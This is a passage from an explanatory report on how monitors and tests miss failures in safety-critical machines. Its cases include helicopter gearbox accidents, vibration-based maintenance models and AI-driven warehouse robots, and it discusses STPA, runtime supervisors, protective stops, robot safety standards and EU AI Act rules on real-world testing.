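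Other gearboxes provide stronger evidence that the vibration system could not detect this kind of damage. A review covered every case of damage to the outer race of a planet-gear bearing on this type of helicopter between the accident and August 2010, and found no change in vibration in any of them. Bearings produce weak, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance. A planet gear's bearing also circles inside the gearbox, so its vibration reaches the sensor by a constantly changing route and mixes with the noise of the other gears. The same system worked well on the tail rotor's drive-shaft bearings, which had sensors close by.

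The cockpit microphone recorded a change 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the oil-pressure warning. Sound at multiples of 35.7 Hz suddenly became stronger, though too faintly for anyone to hear. A damaged spot on the ring gear would produce this pattern, because it would meet all eight planet gears in each turn of the rotor. At 268 turns a minute, that is 268 × 8 / 60 = 35.7 knocks a second. Jarvis and Sleight think the planet gear had already damaged the ring gear when the sound changed. The vibration system had last measured the ring gear 33 minutes earlier.

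### One metal particle

The manufacturer relied mainly on metal debris, not vibration, to detect damage to these bearings. Normally, a worn race sheds flakes of metal, a process called *spalling*. The oil carries the flakes past a magnetic detector, which triggers an alert when metal bridges a gap of about 2.3 mm. In certification tests of slow bearing damage, the detector near the planet gears caught enough particles to give adequate warning. But the designers also fitted a ring of magnets below these gears to protect the rest of the gearbox, and these magnets could trap particles before they reached another detector further down.

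The detector near the planet gears recorded 667 alerts on 24 March 2009, eight days before the accident. Jarvis and Sleight could not explain why there were so many. The ground computer didn't display the alerts because the helicopter's data card had not closed down properly. More alerts the next day led engineers to find a particle 2.88 mm long, and they began planning to replace the gearbox.

The engineers then misidentified the particle as silver or cadmium plating, which the manufacturer's instructions described as "unimportant", and cancelled the replacement. A laboratory later found that it came from the outer race of the gear that failed. The maintenance manual also required the engineers to open the planet-gear module and check its magnets for more particles, but they didn't. From calls and emails that day, the manufacturer's staff believed that the particles came from a different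 part of the gearbox and that the operator had already completed the required checks.

A false vibration alarm may have made this worse. The engineers had noticed an unusual trend on another gear, which turned out to be an error in the ground computer. The trend made them think they had a complex problem and should ask the manufacturer for help. Jarvis and Sleight think the engineers would probably have followed the manual if they had found only the particle. The engineers did check the detectors repeatedly over the next 31 flying hours, but found nothing more.

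### A second loss in Norway

On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP, a closely related helicopter, lost its rotor near Bergen, killing all 13 people on board. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) again found a fatigue fracture in one of the eight final-stage planet gears. The crew received no warning before the rotor came off.

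The manufacturer had removed the ring of magnets after the first accident. Accident Investigation Board Norway found no evidence that the operator's maintenance contributed to the second. The crack had started at a tiny pit on the bearing's outer race and spread mostly below the surface, so it shed little metal. According to the board, the cracks developed in at most 260 flight hours.

In a test that the manufacturer began after the 2009 accident, the debris system's overall detection efficiency was 12%. The manufacturer considered this enough to detect ordinary spalling in time, but the investigators did not consider it adequate for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Both views could seem reasonable because the chance of detecting a failing gear depends on how many particles it sheds. If the system has an independent 12% chance of catching each particle, the chance of missing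 all of them is 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.2%, when a gear sheds 50 particles, but 0.88⁵, or about 53%, when it sheds five.

The test rig also lacked the helicopter's standard oil cooler, so the test couldn't show that the cooler trapped the largest particles before they reached the oil filter, where mechanics might have found them. Investigators learned that the cooler did this only when they found particles in the one from the crashed helicopter.

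Jarvis and Sleight had suggested in 2011 that a crack might start below the surface at a flaw in the metal and release no particles until it broke through. This was not quite what happened in Norway, but Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that the manufacturer and the European regulator could have done more to follow up the suggestion. The manufacturer had also not routinely examined planet gears that mechanics rejected for spalling. After the 2009 accident, it found that a gear removed in 2005 had a crack that an earlier laboratory examination had missed.

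The in-service monitors on these helicopters did not use machine learning. The two investigations show that a monitor can miss a failure in a part that the whole aircraft depends on, even when it works well on other parts. The accidents don't show that monitoring is useless, because accident investigations start with the failures that monitors missed. Jarvis and Sleight describe vibration monitoring as a significant improvement in helicopter safety.

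They are weaker evidence that ignoring consequences causes accidents. In its safety analysis for the EC 225 LP, the manufacturer recognised that a broken planet gear could destroy the helicopter, since no other part could take over its load. But it rated the failure "extremely improbable" and listed no measure to prevent it. A similar helicopter had already crashed in Brunei in 1980 after a planet gear broke up. The designers knew the loss but underestimated its probability, unlike in the pump example, where the probability is known and the loss is neglected.

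### The model and the maintenance planner

A developer could reasonably reply that the vibration model should only estimate condition, and that a maintenance planner who knows the plant should judge criticality and decide what to repair first. The same model can then serve many plants, and nobody has to retrain it when a standby pump goes out for repair. Keeping condition and criticality separate also preserves information that a combined score would lose. An expected loss of 2.0 could mean a 2% chance of losing cooling or the certain failure of a conveyor motor, and the plant would probably respond to these differently.

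The reply holds if the planner receives a usable probability for every machine and knows the current state of the plant. It fails if the software opens a work order whenever a score passes a fixed limit. Suppose an inspection costs $c$ and always prevents the failure. It is worth doing when $pL > c$, so the right limit for each machine is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L}$$

If an inspection costs 0.5 units, the limit is 25% for the conveyor motor and 0.5% for a cooling pump without a standby. With a single limit of 5% for all machines, a mechanic would inspect the motor, where the visit costs more than it saves, and nobody would inspect the pump. Whoever chose that limit also judged how serious the consequences of a failure would be, perhaps without realising it.

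Many arrangements fall between these two. If the software shows only the ten highest-scoring machines and the pump ranks fortieth, a planner who knows exactly how important the pump is may still have no reason to look at it. Sending the planner every score, or giving each machine its own limit, would fix this. But a limit of 0.5% will probably cause many more false alarms than one of 25%, and the model may not be accurate enough to distinguish such small probabilities.

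The 2009 accident shows that having a person make the decision isn't always enough. The helicopter industry treated vibration monitoring as advice to engineers, who were responsible for deciding whether a gearbox was fit to fly. After the particle was found, they planned a replacement but cancelled it because they had the wrong information about the gearbox's condition. In Norway, the monitors gave no warning.

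Given that limitation, a planner can avoid relying on the monitor for the most critical parts. The Accident Investigation Board Norway argues that the safety of a part like the planet gear should not depend on debris detection. The operating limit for the EC 225 LP's planet gears has come down from the original 4,400 flight hours to 1,100, and it applies whatever the monitors indicate. Replacing the gears earlier leaves less time for a crack to start, but it can't rule one out, because the cracks in Norway took no more than 260 hours to develop.

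## Tests and safeguards meant to find missing conditions

Replacing a gear after a fixed number of hours gives some protection even when no monitor detects a crack. Few systems have such a simple safeguard, so engineers usually have to find what their tests omitted. Combinatorial testing and oversampling can't do this, because engineers have to name a condition before they can vary it. Testing with a customer's goods or in the customer's building can expose under-sampled and fixed conditions that nobody named. It is less likely to expose an omitted consequence, such as a queue that nobody measures, so engineers also need methods that start from the harm.

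### Copying the customer's site

Boston Dynamics makes Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. Sharon Aluma, a product manager at the company, describes a laboratory where engineers copy each customer's dock layout, conveyors and containers. They make boxes to the customer's specifications or sometimes test with products the customer has sent. In separate test cells, robots repeat the same box-handling movements for long periods so that engineers can find parts that might fail.

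In the laboratory, the engineers can vary conditions that a standard test would keep fixed. For example, Stretch's arm has to move differently in a container with a low ceiling. Long runs should also expose some kinds of wear. But Aluma gives no failure rates for the laboratory or for customers' sites, so we can't tell from this company account how many problems the laboratory tests catch.

A test box built from a specification has the right size and weight, but it is new, whereas a box that has spent weeks in a damp container may sag. Products from the customer are more realistic, although the customer chooses which ones to send and when. Ultra Robotics tested its robot for two weeks but missed the effect of fresh labels.

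### Testing on site before relying on the system

Before a customer accepts a robot, the supplier can test it in the building where it will work, with the parcels that normally arrive there. If the contract allows a failure rate of 2%, the invented robot, which fails on 2.95% of picks in service, should be rejected. It would pass a test of 200 picks that allows four failures about 29% of the time, but would pass a test of 1,000 picks that allows 20 failures only about 4% of the time.

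The longer test of 1,000 picks would take less than three hours at one pick every ten seconds. If the supplier ran it in a single afternoon, the season, the time of day and that week's sales promotions would not vary. Spreading the same 1,000 picks over several weeks would cover more conditions.

In *shadow operation*, a new system receives live data and makes decisions, but the existing system or a person still does the work, so a bad decision does no harm. This suits a vibration model, which only gives advice. A plant can record the model's scores without showing them to the mechanics, then compare the scores with what the mechanics find. Somebody should decide beforehand what to do if the cooling pump gets an alarming score. If ten of the plant's bearings fail each year, a three-month trial would include only two or three failures.

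Shadow operation is less informative for a picking robot. If the new software chooses the same pick as the old software 70% of the time, the results of those picks apply to both, but nobody learns whether the new software's choices would have worked in the other 30% of cases. Shadow operation is even less informative for a traffic platform, because gating creates a queue only when a signal holds cars back, so the platform never produces the queue that engineers need to measure.

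Engineers have to let a system act to see the effects of its own actions. Introducing it in stages limits the damage while they look for problems. A warehouse might start with one robot arm, then expand to one line and then the whole building, continuing only if failures stay below an agreed limit. The Siemens engineers used a similar rule between rounds of training.

A small first stage of deployment can miss a rare problem. One arm making a pick every ten seconds completes 8,640 picks a day. If a problem occurs on average once in 100,000 picks, a week with one arm has about a 55% chance of missing it. A small stage can also miss problems that occur only when more robots are running and interfere with one another.

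### Working back from a loss

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at MIT, start with the losses they want to prevent, then work back to the commands that could cause those losses and the reasons for those commands. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) applies STPA to a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. Negri, who leads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented the case at an MIT workshop. The equivalent of a pick-rate test for this robot would count deliveries per hour, since it doesn't pick items.

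The robot travels at up to 2 m/s among people. It has a depth camera and a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction 30 times a second. A neural network combines their data into a picture of the surroundings.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses, which here are injury to a worker, damage to the warehouse and lost working time. They then list the *hazards*, which are states that could lead to a loss, such as the robot moving fast near a person. Each hazard leads to a rule. For example, the robot must slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m.
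2. They draw a diagram showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. In Negri's case, this shows that the human operator receives only periodic logs and so can't see in real time that the robot's perception is getting worse.
3. They go through the commands and information in the diagram and ask how each could be unsafe. Negri lists nine *unsafe control actions*, which include the examples below.
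4. They look for reasons why each unsafe control action might happen, including cases where every part works as designed.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | No stop command when a person is within braking distance |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The neural network confidently misidentifies something in an unfamiliar scene |
| Badly timed | The robot starts moving again with a person 0.8 m away |
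| Wrong duration | The robot stays stopped because it has mistaken an object for a person |

A stop command could also arrive too late. In one of Negri's scenarios, a site runs 50 robots with a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, a robot would travel 36 cm before responding instead of about 4 cm. A test that counted deliveries might show an improvement, because 50 robots can carry more than 20, but it would not measure whether stop commands arrive in time to protect workers.

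In another scenario, 15 people and eight other robots are near the robot. Each component meets its own specification, but the total delay is 116 milliseconds, above the target of 100, which separate component tests would not reveal. Negri doesn't say whether these figures are measurements or assumptions. The case also limits each zone to 40 robots, so unless one of the numbers is a mistake, a site could exceed the 20 in the scenario while staying within the operational design domain.

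Analysts could use the same method to find the missing conditions in the other two systems. For the maintenance model, they could start with a failed emergency shutdown and trace it to a work order that nobody issued because the cooling pump's vibration score was below a general limit. For perimeter control, they could start with a delayed ambulance and trace it to a boundary signal that stayed red after its queue had reached the upstream junction.

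### From analysis to test

STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so engineers still have to turn its results into tests. One of Negri's targets is for the robot to detect at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which allows about 1,000 misses. According to another part of the case, the robot might fail to recognise people in yellow vests if its training data didn't include them. If such people appeared in 500 of the scenarios, the robot could miss all of them and still meet the target. A separate target for each important condition would prevent this.

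Negri proposes a 30-day pilot with ten robots, followed by a six-month trial with 120. Ten robots could not reproduce the delay that appears with 50 unless engineers simulated the extra load. Even if the robots ran continuously, the pilot would provide only 7,200 robot-hours. If no injuries occurred in that time, the 3/$n$ rule would give an upper bound on the injury rate of one per 2,400 robot-hours. At that rate, the larger trial would have more than one injury a day. The pilot may help find faults, but it can't show that the robots are safe enough for the next stage.

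STPA can also miss hazards that the analysts never imagine. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The hazards in Negri's case concern the robot's position, speed and ability to move, so an analysis that works back from them would not lead to a leaking can.

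EHS Today argues that a risk assessment of the site would have caught the danger. That is possible, but the questions it suggests, about floors, overhead obstructions and narrow passages, would not have led anyone to the can either.

Negri also claims that two of the nine unsafe control actions would be hard to find with *failure mode and effects analysis*, an older method for examining how each component could fail. The claim is plausible because neither action requires a broken part. But Negri doesn't report using both methods on this robot, so the case can't show how many more problems can be found with STPA.

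### Monitoring conditions after installation

Some conditions change after testing has finished. In another of Negri's scenarios, the warehouse lighting becomes bluer and the robot's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. The original design has nothing to detect the drop.

Engineers can monitor the inputs, the outcomes or both. A sensor that measured the colour of the light could give a warning before accuracy fell much, but only if somebody had thought to include one. Monitoring outcomes doesn't require knowing the cause, but it takes longer to reveal a problem. Negri proposes an investigation whenever a safety measure gets more than 5% worse. If accuracy fell steadily, it would take almost ten weeks to reach that threshold. Staff would also have to check a sample of the robot's detections, because the robot can't record which people it has missed.

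Negri proposes a *runtime safety supervisor*, software that checks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes and failing sensors while the robot works. If it finds a problem, it must slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. A robot at full speed could travel up to 4 m in that time, so slowing down can't replace an emergency stop.

False alarms are a serious limitation. If a monitor checked each of 100 robots once a second and wrongly detected a problem once in 100,000 checks, it would cause about 86 unnecessary slowdowns a day. If two situations a day really needed a slowdown, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Staff might start to ignore the alarms or make the monitor less sensitive. The slowdowns can also cause problems, for example if a worker steps into another robot's path to get around a slow one.

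### A protective stop without AI

EHS Today argues that the system that stops a robot near people should be separate from the AI that steers it. The safety system might be a laser scanner that triggers the brakes whenever anything enters a set area. Engineers can test such a simple rule thoroughly and give it a *performance level*, a rating of how reliably a safety function works, including when parts fail.

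The area has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the response time and $a$ the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.2 m to stop if its response time is 0.1 seconds and it decelerates at 2 m/s². A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would cover another 1.65 m while the robot stops. The scanner therefore has to detect people almost 3 m away, which could cause many unnecessary stops in a busy aisle. At 0.5 m/s, the total falls to about 64 cm, so slowing down in crowded areas makes the simple rule more practical.

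Negri argues that older safety standards assume designers can specify a machine's behaviour completely, list its faults and validate it once. These assumptions hold poorly for AI-controlled robots but well for a simple protective stop, which is a good reason to keep the stop separate from the AI controller.

Separate software may not be enough, though. If the AI and the protective stop use the same laser scanner, dust on its window could affect both. This is a common-cause failure, like contaminated oil in two pumps. A stop command sent by radio can also fail. In Negri's case, interference blocks a command, and the robot cannot detect that it missed one. The proposed fix repeats an unacknowledged command three times, but all of them would be blocked if the interference lasted long enough.

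Stopping a machine protects people only if stopping it is safe. EHS Today notes that a two-legged robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over if it loses power, and could land on a worker. Stopping a cooling pump may cause the accident that engineers want to prevent. A traffic platform can return to fixed signal timings, but the queues it has already created won't clear immediately. A scanner that detects nearby people would not have prevented the bear-repellent accident.

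### Standards for robots and road vehicles

R15.08 is the main American safety standard for industrial mobile robots. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 covers the robot's design, Part 2, from 2023, covers its installation at a particular site, and Part 3 covers its use. Part 1 calls for the manufacturer to document the environment in which the robot can operate with acceptable risk.

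Part 2 requires a risk assessment for each site. EHS Today says the organisation that deploys the robots must do this, while The Robot Report says the duty falls to the system integrator, the company that adapts the robots to the site. The integrator must reduce the risks to an acceptable level and document any that remain. A customer who later modifies the system takes on the responsibilities of a manufacturer or integrator.

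Part 3 came out on 23 April 2026, according to A3 (2026), the trade association that develops the standard. It covers the customer's responsibilities, including managing changes to the robots and their surroundings. This could help with conditions that appear after installation, if somebody recognises a new lamp or type of packaging as a change. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it doesn't cover fixed arms such as Amazon's Robin.

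ISO 21448 covers road vehicle systems that work as designed but still cause danger. For example, a camera in perfect condition may fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun. Exponent distinguishes such performance limits from the hardware and software faults that traditional functional safety covers.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, separates dangerous situations that developers know about from those they haven't discovered. Developers reduce the known dangers by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle can operate, then use wider testing to look for unknown ones. Exponent sees the approach as a possible model for warehouse robots.

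### Field testing under EU law

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act allows companies to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them, but does not require it. The article originally covered only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to high-risk AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws.

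Machinery, including robots, comes under a new Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing of high-risk AI. A state that allows it must adopt a framework, notify the European Commission and require the company to agree a testing plan with the relevant authority. A robot maker may therefore be able to test under these rules in one country but not in another.

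The Act normally limits a real-world test to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. A test from January to June would miss the Christmas rush, when a warehouse may have more parcels, temporary staff and unusual packaging.

The 2026 changes also postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Extended rules on real-world testing |
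| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including new AI requirements for machinery |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026) gives the date for the testing rules, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the date for the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP also notes that the effect of the regulation's AI requirements will depend on details the Commission has yet to decide. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale, so they could help find conditions that appear only in service.

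An AI system's high-risk status depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or quality control, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that detects people would probably qualify, while software that only ranks parcels for picking probably would not. A model that monitors a pump's vibration is harder to classify because the answer may depend on what relies on the pump, such as an emergency shutdown that a missed fault could disable.

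### Laboratory or field

Supporters of richer laboratory tests have good reasons to want problems found before deployment. A failed field trial can injure people who never chose to take part, and the warehouse vehicle that EHS Today uses as an example weighs 3,000 pounds. Exponent notes that full-scale tests of cranes and other heavy machinery may be impractical or unsafe. Field conditions are also hard to repeat, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

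EHS Today argues that real sites have conditions no certification process can anticipate. Ultra's fresh labels are a good example, because its engineers had no apparent reason to test the age of a label.

Fauna Robotics discovered its carpet problem in an office and then tested a range of carpets. This order is sensible when the first failure does little harm. Because a robot that fails to stop for people could injure someone, engineers should test stopping in a laboratory first and keep a separate protective stop when they move to a real site.

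Counting the faults that each method finds would help engineers decide how much effort to put into each. Suppose laboratory tests find $n_1$ faults, a field trial of the same system finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults appear in both. Ecologists use the same kind of data to estimate animal populations, and the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the laboratory finds 30 faults and the field trial finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 12, or 50. The two methods have found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that a fault found in the laboratory is no more likely than any other to appear in the field. In practice, obvious faults tend to appear in both, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither method could find, such as blocked junctions that nobody monitors.
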